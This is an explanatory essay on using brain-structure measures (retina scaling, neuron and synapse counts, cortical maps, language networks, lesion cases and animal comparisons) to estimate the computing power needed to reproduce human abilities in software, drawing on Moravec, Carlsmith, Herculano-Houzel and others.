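# Using the size and complexity of brain structures to estimate how hard human abilities are to reproduce in software

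## What the method claims and the brain facts it starts from

Some AI forecasters judge how hard a human ability will be to reproduce in software by looking at the brain tissue that produces it. They pick a part of the brain whose job software can already do, find how much computing the software uses, and scale that figure up by size to a larger part of the brain or to all of it. Size can mean mass, volume, or the number of neurons (the brain's signalling cells) or synapses (the junctions through which one neuron influences another). The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, and people have mostly used it to guess when computers would be powerful enough to match a human.

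The classic starting point is the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It starts processing what the eye sees, then passes its output on through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, for other parts of the brain to work on. Robot-vision programs find edges and movement in video, as the retina does in what we see, so the computing power they use gives a rough estimate of what the retina's work requires. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reasoned that the whole brain needs about 100,000 times as much computing power as the retina because it is about 100,000 times as large.

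Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this the functional method. In general form it is:

> cost of target = cost of reference region × (size of target ÷ size of reference region)ᵃ × q

The reference region is the part whose function software already matches, and the fraction in brackets is the scale factor. The exponent *a* sets how fast the required resources grow with size; at *a* = 1, twice the tissue requires twice the resources. The multiplier *q* corrects for differences in complexity. If reproducing the function of a gram of the target takes ten times the resources needed for a gram of the reference region, *q* is 10. Moravec's one-step answer omits both terms, which is the same as setting both to 1, the usual practice.

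Estimates now give the required computing power in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic or just move data, so the conversion is loose, but Carlsmith treats one calculation as roughly one FLOP, which makes 1 MIPS about a million FLOP/s. The V100, a graphics processor that sold for around $10,000 in 2020, reaches about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Wikipedia list *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* puts a 2022 consumer graphics card at about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in AI applications.

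To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose software running at 10⁹ FLOP/s does everything that 0.1 grams of tissue does, and the target weighs 1,000 grams. The scale factor is 10,000, so with *a* and *q* at 1 the target needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. If *a* is 0.75, the estimate falls to 10¹² FLOP/s, because 10,000 to the power 0.75 is 1,000. If *a* is 1.25, it rises to 10¹⁴. A fairly mild disagreement about the exponent can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 100, even with *q* fixed. The choice of what to count matters even more. Carlsmith's scale factors from retina to brain range from about a thousand, based on neurons, to about a million, based on synapses.

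Carlsmith puts less weight on this method than on estimating the computation of neurons and synapses directly, and his reasons correspond to terms in the formula. He doubts that anyone knows how much computation it takes to do *everything* the reference region does. For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, he also doubts that anyone knows how much of the tissue is used for the task the software performs, so the size of the reference region is uncertain. And the retina differs from the rest of the brain in ways that could make *q* much larger or smaller than 1.

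### What "hard" means here

The formula gives run compute, the computing power needed to operate a finished system, which is only one measure of how hard an ability is to reproduce.

Another is training compute, the total arithmetic spent on producing the system. An artificial neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on roughly 5 million games against itself. Moravec had already separated training from running in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, doing the learning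 once and copying the results into every robot sold.

There is also design difficulty, which nobody measures in FLOP. It is how much people have to discover or specify before they can build or train the system.

Tissue size is most useful for estimating run compute. The tissue performs the function and takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so a function that occupies more of it plausibly involves more computation. The link to training compute is indirect. Training means running the system many times, so a system that needs more compute to run tends to need more to train, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors framework builds on that connection. Tissue size is least useful for estimating design difficulty. We can't tell from a structure's mass whether it contains a thousand different circuits or one circuit repeated a thousand times, and an engineer who has worked out one circuit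 can repeat it with almost no further ingenuity.

As Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write, so an estimate of training compute captures part of the design problem. It doesn't capture all of it, because someone still has to know which kind of training produces which ability. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he warned that even with computers fast enough to run the software, creating it could be extremely or even prohibitively difficult.

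### Neurons, synapses and how often they fire

A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, a tree of fine branches. When the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses at its far end. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is why people often treat a synapse as the brain's rough counterpart to a parameter.

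The standard count of 86 billion neurons comes from Azevedo and colleagues, who in 2009 reduced four male brains to a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that took up a neuron-specific stain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four brains statistically supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, on five women aged 71 to 84, used the same technique and averaged 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. It hardly matters here, because an error of a third is small in a calculation whose other terms are uncertain by factors of ten.

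The nine brains in those two studies weighed about 1.4 kg on average. Among the five women in Goriely's data, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. Five elderly brains prove very little, but they are a reason not to treat mass and neuron count as interchangeable, even within one species.

Synapse counts are less certain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, starts with the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Microscope samples suggest that the neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with some 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. AI Impacts found no convincing measurements for the rest of the brain, so it extrapolated from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) and energy use (44%). If synapses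 are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴. If they are proportional to energy use, it has about 2.3 times as many, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Carlsmith gives a wider range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

The number of synapses also affects estimates of memory, which a figure in FLOP/s leaves out. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, so 10¹⁴ synapses hold 10¹⁴ bytes. Carlsmith calculates that matching this would take about 3,000 V100s, or 30,000 at the higher synapse count. He assumes throughout that memory and data transfer are adequate, so his figures alone are not enough to establish that any particular computer would be sufficient.

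Most neurons fire rarely. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, based largely on how much energy spikes use. The energy the cortex consumes would support about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. That number comes from a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, which also found that an average of 1.8 in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings give higher rates, from about 3 to 18 per second in the visual cortex of cats and macaques, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons, and perhaps 90% of neurons fire too seldom to register. A neuron can briefly fire hundreds of times per second. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power used 100 spikes per second as the average, which alone inflated them at least fiftyfold by AI Impacts' figures.

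What Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses. He multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by his preferred 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second across the whole brain. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This method needs no reference region, so it is a partly independent check on the functional method.

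### Matching a function or copying the tissue

Replicating a function means matching the brain's performance at it, by any internal method. A program that recognises faces as well as people do has replicated face recognition, even if nothing inside it resembles a neuron. Emulation means trying to copy the brain's own cells and wiring in software. The functional method concerns only replication, as Moravec made explicit. His whole-brain figure works out at about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together.

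The two projects can require vastly different amounts of computation, which Carlsmith illustrates with a computer chip. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked, and assumed one operation per transistor per tick, would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, smaller by a factor of 200,000. There may be a similar gap for brains, though nobody knows how large it is. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulation range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

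Unlike replicating a function, emulation also requires a scan of the tissue and a map of its wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the electron microscopy for one human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion. A wiring map alone is not enough. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

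### A budget that is enough

Even if every term in the formula is right, the result is only an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when you know of just one other bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know how few a better engineer could use. If the old bridge is steel, the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer, and he has the same complaint about talk of a computer equivalent to the brain.

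If the terms being multiplied are wrong, the resulting estimate may not even be enough. Software that omits some of what the retina does will lead to an underestimate of the computing needed to match it, and the multiplication carries that error through to the whole brain. Inefficient software will lead to an overestimate.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required, but neither number is an estimate of the minimum.

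Some abilities require far less computation than a brain-based budget would suggest. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head occupies a lot of brain tissue for a long time, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith considers spotting predators and food a fairer test of what neural tissue can do, since evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication. Paul Christiano, who advised him on the review, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. A brain-based budget for those tasks would be near the true minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

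## How much of the brain a given function uses

A forecaster who scales up from part of the brain needs to know how large that part is. The retina is easy to measure because it is a separate sheet of tissue. The tissue behind most functions is not separated from the rest of the brain this way, so researchers have to decide which tissue belongs to which function. They do this by counting cells, mapping the surface of the cortex, scanning people as they perform a task, and studying what people can still do when part of the brain is missing.

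### Counting cells

Azevedo and colleagues, whose four male brains gave the figure of 86 billion neurons, also counted the main divisions of the brain separately. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, listed their averages:

| Region | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% | 13 million |
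| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% | 450 million |
| Brainstem and the rest (by subtraction) | about 121 g | 8% | about 1 billion | about 1% | about 8 million |
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 100% | 86 billion | 100% | 57 million |

White matter consists of bundles of axons that connect brain areas. "The rest" means deep structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. The neuron count for "the rest" is accurate only to within a factor of about two, because the totals are rounded to the nearest billion. All the figures come from human tissue.

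The cerebellum makes up a tenth of the brain's mass but contains four-fifths of its neurons. A gram of cerebellum contains about 35 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. So a forecaster who uses neuron count to scale up from a piece of cortex to the whole brain is mostly counting neurons in the cerebellum. Going from the entire cortex to the whole brain multiplies an estimate based on mass by 1.2, and one based on neuron count by more than 5.

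Other studies have produced rather different counts. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three that put the average number of neurons in the cortex at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals in the same study differed by a factor of two or more. Herculano-Houzel cites a 1992 estimate of 101 billion for the cerebellum. Goriely points out that some types of neuron don't take up the stain used to count them, and that different teams may cut the brain at slightly different landmarks.

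Counting the neurons a function uses also requires cutting out the tissue involved, and few functions have visible boundaries. In *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013) studied how neurons are distributed along the cortex. They did not divide it by function because they had no visible landmarks for finding all the borders reliably. Instead, they cut one hemisphere into 101 slices and counted the neurons in each.

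Human cell counts are hard to find for many of the deep brain structures, such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Neuroscientists have counted the cells in each region of the mouse brain, so some AI forecasters take a structure's share of the mouse total and apply it to the human total. Maps of the cortex give a good reason to distrust these extrapolations.

### Mapping the cortex

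Neuroscientists divide the cortex into areas by examining its cells and connections and by finding out what makes its neurons respond. David Van Essen, in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, a chapter he wrote in 2002, plotted the results of several brain-scanning studies on a digital model of one person's right hemisphere. He made a similar map for a macaque monkey, whose visual system researchers had studied in far more detail. The shares are of the cortex's surface area:

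| Main use of the cortex | Human | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 27% | 52% |
| Hearing | 8% | 3% |
| Touch and body sense | 7% | 10% |
| Movement | 7% | 8% |
| Everything else, including thought, emotion and human language | 51% | about 26% |

The primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, takes up 13% of the cortex in macaques but only 2.2% in humans. Since this share differs about sixfold between two primates, we can't reliably infer the proportions of a human brain from those of a mouse brain.

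Van Essen called the human assignments provisional. The functions of neighbouring regions mix near the border, and even a well-defined area such as V1 can be twice as large in one individual as in another.

Twenty years later, Sereno and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, found a similar total with a different method. Much of the cortex forms maps, in which neighbouring points on the retina, neighbouring sound frequencies or neighbouring parts of the body activate neighbouring tissue. The researchers scanned volunteers while a wedge-shaped image rotated around their field of view, while sounds swept up and down in pitch, and while they moved parts of their body one at a time between face and foot. They counted a patch of cortex as a map if its points responded at different stages of the sequence. They divided the mapped cortex into 117 areas,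 57 of them visual. The mapped cortex covers 47% of the cortical surface, compared with 49% for Van Essen's combined figures for vision, hearing, touch and movement.

That agreement supports the total more than the split between functions, since some of the areas respond to both sight and touch. A map also shows only what kind of signal reaches the tissue, and the tissue may be doing other things with that signal. Some maps may be too small to see on a typical scan, which can tell apart blocks of tissue 2–3 mm wide. In owl monkeys, a map of a quarter of the visual field can be narrower than that.

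Surface area is not a reliable substitute for neuron count either. In the hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues sliced, each square millimetre of surface covered about 20,000 neurons at the front of the brain and more than 90,000 in V1. The number of neurons per milligram varied about fivefold, and the rear of the hemisphere had 23% of the grey matter, the layer that contains the cell bodies, but 33% of the neurons. These figures come from one 65-year-old woman, though *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* describes an earlier study of four primate species in which V1 was also the densest part of the cortex.

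Together, these figures show how much the choice of tissue and unit can affect an estimate. Suppose a program matches everything the visual cortex does. If mass is proportional to surface area, the visual cortex weighs about 330 grams, and the whole brain is 4.5 times as heavy. If the program matches only V1, which makes up 2.2% of the cortex and weighs about 27 grams, the scale factor rises to 56. If the unit is neurons, V1's dense tissue has roughly 4% of the neurons in the cortex, or about 650 million, and the whole brain has some 130 times as many. These choices change the estimate nearly thirtyfold, even before considering how much computing the program uses.

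### Finding language with a scanner

Nobody has found a map for language like the ones for vision, so researchers look for language tissue by comparing brain activity during two tasks. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen where neurons are active. Most of their 806 volunteers read sentences and then strings of made-up words. Tissue that responds more to the sentences may process language.

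Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people. The same spot may belong to the language network in one brain and to a neighbouring network in another, so averaging over many brains blurs the borders. Lipkin and colleagues therefore located the language network in each person separately before combining the results. Their atlas can't be used to estimate how large the network is, because they set its size in advance by keeping the 10% of the scanned volume that responded most strongly in each person.

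The brain areas a scan identifies also depend on the comparison task. Comparing sentences with made-up words cancels out most of the activity involved in seeing and pronouncing words, because made-up words also have letters and sounds. By design, this comparison also leaves out the activity involved in following a longer passage. A less closely matched comparison includes tissue that has little to do with language. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood* notes that a language task using pictures or text will activate visual areas unless the comparison task is equally demanding visually.

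Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT who also worked on the atlas, has since led a wider search. According to MIT, her team used scans of more than 700 people and found 17 further regions that appear to play a role in language, including parts of the cerebellum and the hippocampus. The university gives their size as about 5% of the brain's volume, or a large strawberry, but 5% of a 1,500-gram brain is 75 grams, which is much heavier than a strawberry. The whole language-selective network is about 3.5% of grey matter, or a little over 20 grams, which is much closer. The neuron count is even harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the network is in the cerebellum, where each gram has as many neurons as 35 grams of cortex.

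Fedorenko defines language narrowly. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), she describes the brain's language network as "basically a glorified parser" and places thinking outside it. A chatbot that answers questions and writes programs does much more than parse, so this small network is probably the wrong region to match it with when estimating how much larger the whole brain is. If the right region is 5% of the brain, the whole brain is 20 times as large. If it is the half of the cortex that Van Essen left for thought, emotion and language, the whole brain is only about 2.4 times as heavy.

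### Whether functions sit in regions

All these measurements assume that a function is located in a particular part of the brain. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, doubts this for most of the brain. Carlsmith interviewed him for his review, and Open Philanthropy published the notes as *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Neuroscientists have long tried to assign an understandable function to each small region of the brain. Meister expects this to have little success because the regions are "massively interconnected", and a signal injected into one turns up in many others. Someone recording from the hippocampus, for example, can't tell which features of the spikes matter to what the brain is doing and which are by-products of how the tissue works.

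Meister makes an exception for the retina, because its job is fairly unambiguous, information flows through it almost entirely in one direction, and an experimenter can control its input exactly. He would say much the same of some circuits close to the muscles, such as those that generate the rhythm of walking.

The scanning evidence supports part of his view. In one of the studies in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, all five people had language regions in the same six zones of the cortex, and three or four of the five had regions in several more. So language occupies scattered patches among those of other networks, rather than a single region. But the patches are consistent from person to person, and some are very selective. One language area in the cerebellum responds strongly to sentences and not at all to a hard spatial-memory task.

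Specialised regions can still be interconnected, which makes the size of a reference region much less certain. A patch of cortex may respond only to faces and still depend on a dozen other areas to recognise one. The function then uses more tissue than the patch, so the scale factor and the estimate for the whole brain are too high. It is just as easy to make the estimate too low by using software that does only part of what the patch does. Both errors should be small for the retina, which is a good reason to start there even though it is an unusual part of the brain.

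### People who lack part of the brain

A scan shows which tissue is active during a task, but not whether the task requires it. Injuries can help show which tissue is necessary. An adult who has a stroke in the language areas of the left hemisphere often loses some ability to speak or understand language, so at least some of the damaged tissue was necessary. But strokes are imprecise evidence, because the damage follows blood vessels instead of functional borders and can cut axons that only pass through the area.

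By contrast, *The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who have lacked a large part of the brain since birth but have intact language and cognitive abilities. EG is a woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe, the side part of the hemisphere that normally contains much of the language network. C1, who was 14 when researchers scanned her, has no left hemisphere. Both use the right hemisphere for language.

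C1 may still have lost some abilities. Each hemisphere handles most of the movement and touch on the opposite side of the body, and vision in the opposite half of the field of view, so a missing hemisphere would probably affect those abilities more than conversation.

If C1's right hemisphere is of ordinary size, she is missing about 600 grams of tissue and 8 billion neurons, or roughly 40% of a typical brain's mass and 9% of its neurons. People may therefore normally have about twice as much cortex as they need for language and general cognition. This factor of two makes little difference to the estimate, which can change thirtyfold with the choice of reference region.

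The cases are even weaker evidence of how much tissue language itself needs. EG's language network is in the right hemisphere instead of the left, and it may take up as much room there as it would have on the left. Two people with good outcomes are also too few to estimate how often such outcomes occur.

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in the cerebellum, each side of which exchanges signals with the opposite side of the cortex. The right side of EG's cerebellum has a language area, even though the left side of her cortex does not respond to language. C1 has no left cortex, but the right cerebellum's pattern of responses to spoken stories closely resembles the usual one, with a correlation of 0.72. These findings count against the common view that the cerebellum gets its division of labour from the cortex. Some of the brain's layout apparently develops without the connections that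 Meister emphasises.

Damage to the cortex early in life usually affects language less than later damage does, presumably because a young brain can still learn to use other tissue. An adult brain can reorganize itself much less. C1 therefore shows what one hemisphere can learn to do from the start, but it doesn't show that half of an adult brain is spare.

In the cerebellum, by contrast, earlier damage is associated with worse and longer-lasting language problems. This may be because the cerebellum contributes more to learning language than to using it. If so, some of the tissue in an adult brain was mainly useful during learning, and counting all of it would overstate the computing power needed to perform an ability that has already been learned.

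## Which measure of brain size tracks ability in animals

Comparing animals can help test whether the amount of brain tissue behind an ability indicates how hard it is to reproduce, and which unit to measure tissue in. If more tissue makes an ability harder to reproduce, species with more tissue should generally be able to do more. Whether this holds depends heavily on how we measure the amount of tissue.

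Brain mass is a poor measure of ability across species. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, although cows are no smarter. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kg, three times as much as a human brain, and a fin whale's weighs about 7 kg.

One explanation is that a larger body gives the brain more routine work, with more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. But dividing brain mass by body mass favours small animals. The brain makes up about 2% of a human's body mass. According to Carleton University, the share is about the same in a mouse and nearly 15% in an ant.

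Researchers therefore compare an animal's brain with the brain they would expect in a body of that size. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

> EQ = actual brain mass ÷ (k × body massᵇ)

The constants *k* and *b* come from fitting a curve to many species. Among mammals *b* is about ¾, so a mammal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain about 8 times as heavy. An EQ of 1 is average for the group. Scientific American gives EQs of 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen.

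Other EQs fit animals' abilities less well. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites an EQ of 1.3 for the African elephant, about the same as a squirrel's, and notes that capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than the great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. EQ also depends on the comparison group. The human EQ is about seven against other mammals but only three against other primates, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. The shape of the curve relating brain size to body size is also in doubt. *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolutionary trend* (2024) describes an analysis of around 1,500 species in which the largest animals did not have proportionally bigger brains. A formula that predicts proportionally bigger brains for these animals will give them misleadingly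 low EQs.

A forecaster couldn't put an EQ into the scaling formula, because it is not an amount of tissue. At most, a forecaster could use it to estimate how much tissue to subtract for running the body. A typical mammal of our size would have a brain of about 200 grams, so subtracting that from a human brain still leaves 1,300 grams, while the corresponding correction for an ox would remove a much larger share of its brain.

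### Dissolving brains to count their neurons

Researchers used to count neurons by examining thin slices of brain under a microscope and extrapolating. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, which later produced the count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe using it in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They preserved half of the whale's brain, cut it into blocks (148 from the cortex alone) and ground each block in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and since a cell normally has one nucleus, the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. They dyed the DNA, shook the liquid to mix it evenly, counted the nuclei in four tiny samples of known volume, and scaled up to the full volume. To find how many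 of the cells were neurons, they added an antibody that sticks to a protein in neurons' nuclei and checked what share of at least 500 nuclei it had marked.

The whale's cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the 12.8 billion that an earlier team had estimated from slices. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse sampling, because the earlier team used only 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The two teams' estimates for other cells were much closer. Those cells are far more common, so a small sample is less likely to miss them. This makes the explanation plausible, although the new count comes from a single whale.

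Researchers have used the method on more than 200 vertebrate species. Their main finding is that the number of neurons per gram varies widely, in a fairly regular way. In most mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, so each gram contains fewer of them. A milligram of cortical grey matter has about 122,000 neurons in a mouse, 21,000 in a human and 3,700 in an elephant.

Neuron density falls much less in primates than in other mammals as brains get larger. Across non-primate mammals, brain mass scales with the number of neurons to the power 1.29, so a brain twice as heavy has about 70% more neurons. In primates the exponent is 1.13, so it has about 85% more. Scientific American reports a larger difference between narrower groups. An owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice the neurons, while a rodent brain twice as heavy as another has only 60%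 more neurons. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, would weigh 45 kg.

Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, according to counts described in *Bird brains*. A grey parrot's 9-gram brain contains 1.6 billion neurons, slightly more than an owl monkey's 16-gram brain. Crows also match some primates in cognitive ability, according to *NSF Workshop Report*, which would be hard to explain if brain mass were the right measure.

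### Cortical neurons and the elephant

Total neuron count helps explain the abilities of crows and parrots, but not those of elephants. The African elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, and 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. The researchers suggest that the extra neurons help control the trunk or process the very low-pitched sounds elephants use to communicate.

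In the cortex, the elephant had only a third as many neurons as a human. Ranking species by cortical neurons gives a more believable order than ranking them by mass:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |
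| Giraffe | 0.70 kg | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | 1.7 billion |

The pilot whale was for years the exception to the theory that the number of cortical neurons tracks ability. An estimate from brain slices gave it 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice our number, and Scott Alexander called this the problem with the theory in his 2019 Slate Star Codex post *Neurons And Intelligence*. The minke whale result makes that estimate look far too high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict about 3 billion for the pilot whale, although they haven't counted its neurons.

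Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the minke whale between monkeys and great apes in expected cognitive ability. They infer this from its neuron count, not from tests of whales, so their result removes an exception to the rule that neuron count tracks ability but doesn't confirm the rule. They also give reasons to doubt that a whale neuron contributes as much to cognitive ability as a primate neuron. The minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's, and fewer of the tiny spines that receive signals. All of them contain a protein associated with producing heat, so some of their energy may go to keeping the brain warm.

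Counting synapses might deal with part of this problem, since a neuron with more connections can take in more information. But there is no good set of synapse counts to compare across species. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* explains that synapse density is difficult to map across a whole brain and hard to interpret, so its researchers counted neurons as the most practical substitute. Animal comparisons can therefore hardly test synapse count, the measure that gives the largest scale factors from retina to brain.

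Signal speed may also matter. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of their signals. Small, closely packed neurons help with both, because signals have less far to travel.

### Comparing parrots with monkeys

Mammals have a layered cortex. Birds have a forebrain structure called the pallium, which does similar work but mostly groups its neurons in clusters. If ability depends mainly on the number of neurons, a bird and a primate with equal numbers should be about equally capable despite this difference. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tested that prediction with two pairs of animals:

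| | Monkey | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |
| More neurons | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion |

Tegan McCaslin, who ran the study, searched journals for reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, leaving out anything that involved training or contact with people. She summarised each animal's behaviour and, where possible, removed details that would reveal whether it was a bird or a primate. People then rated the "cognitive complexity" of each summary and how much evidence each type of behaviour gave about intelligence.

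A pilot with eight types of behaviour went to 12 online workers and a panel of six that included McCaslin, Paul Christiano and AI Impacts' Katja Grace. A shorter version with four types then went to 104 online workers, and McCaslin analysed the answers of the 77 who understood the instructions. The study's stated total of 83 participants appears to be those 77 plus the panel.

These are the differences in average score among the 77. A plus sign means the first animal named scored higher, and an asterisk marks a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

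| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | Macaw vs grey parrot | Squirrel monkey vs macaw | Owl monkey vs grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | +0.1 | no tool use found in either |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0* | +1.0* |
| Social life | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 | not measured |

Participants considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence. When the scores were weighted by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates had an overall advantage. McCaslin concluded that the results weakly support the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities.

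The evidence only weakly supports neuron count as a measure of ability. In the comparisons within each group, tool use is the only behaviour on which doubling the neurons made a clear difference. The tool-use scores compare an animal that uses tools with one for which McCaslin found no reports of tool use in the wild, and she points out that this may exaggerate the gap. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and both of the smaller-brained animals are wary of unfamiliar objects, so they may have the ability without showing it. Much of the grey parrot evidence came from two sources by one author. The raters weren't experts, and nobody has checked the method on species whose ranking is already known.

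Matching the animals on total neurons also complicates the result. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in the equivalent structures in mammals. The parrots therefore probably had more forebrain neurons than the monkeys they were paired with. If ability depends on the number of forebrain neurons, the parrots should have scored higher overall, but they didn't. The survey may be too noisy to detect the difference.

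### Larger bodies, larger brains

The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks that much of the variation in brain size has little to do with intelligence. When the US defence research programme SyNAPSE was trying to build an artificial brain on the scale of a cat's, Changizi (2010) asked in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment* why anyone would want a cat-sized brain without a cat-sized body. He had collected published lists of various mammals' behaviours and found that the number of behaviours rose with EQ but not with absolute brain size. If he is right, engineers might get a cat's range of behaviour from a much smaller system.

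Neuroscientists don't know why larger animals have so much more brain, which Changizi calls an "embarrassment". He found that the main cortical areas for touch and movement grow at the typical rate for the cortex as bodies get larger. They should grow faster than the rest of the cortex if the extra brain were needed to handle more skin and muscle. Some of the extra structure may be a side effect of size. He told Scientific American that large brains divide into more specialised areas because it is impossible to keep so many neurons directly connected, and that this "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter".

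According to Live Science's *Scientists Race to Create Cat-Level Artificial Brain*, a large mammal's brain is about a million times bigger than an insect's, but mammals show only two or three times as many kinds of behaviour in surveys.

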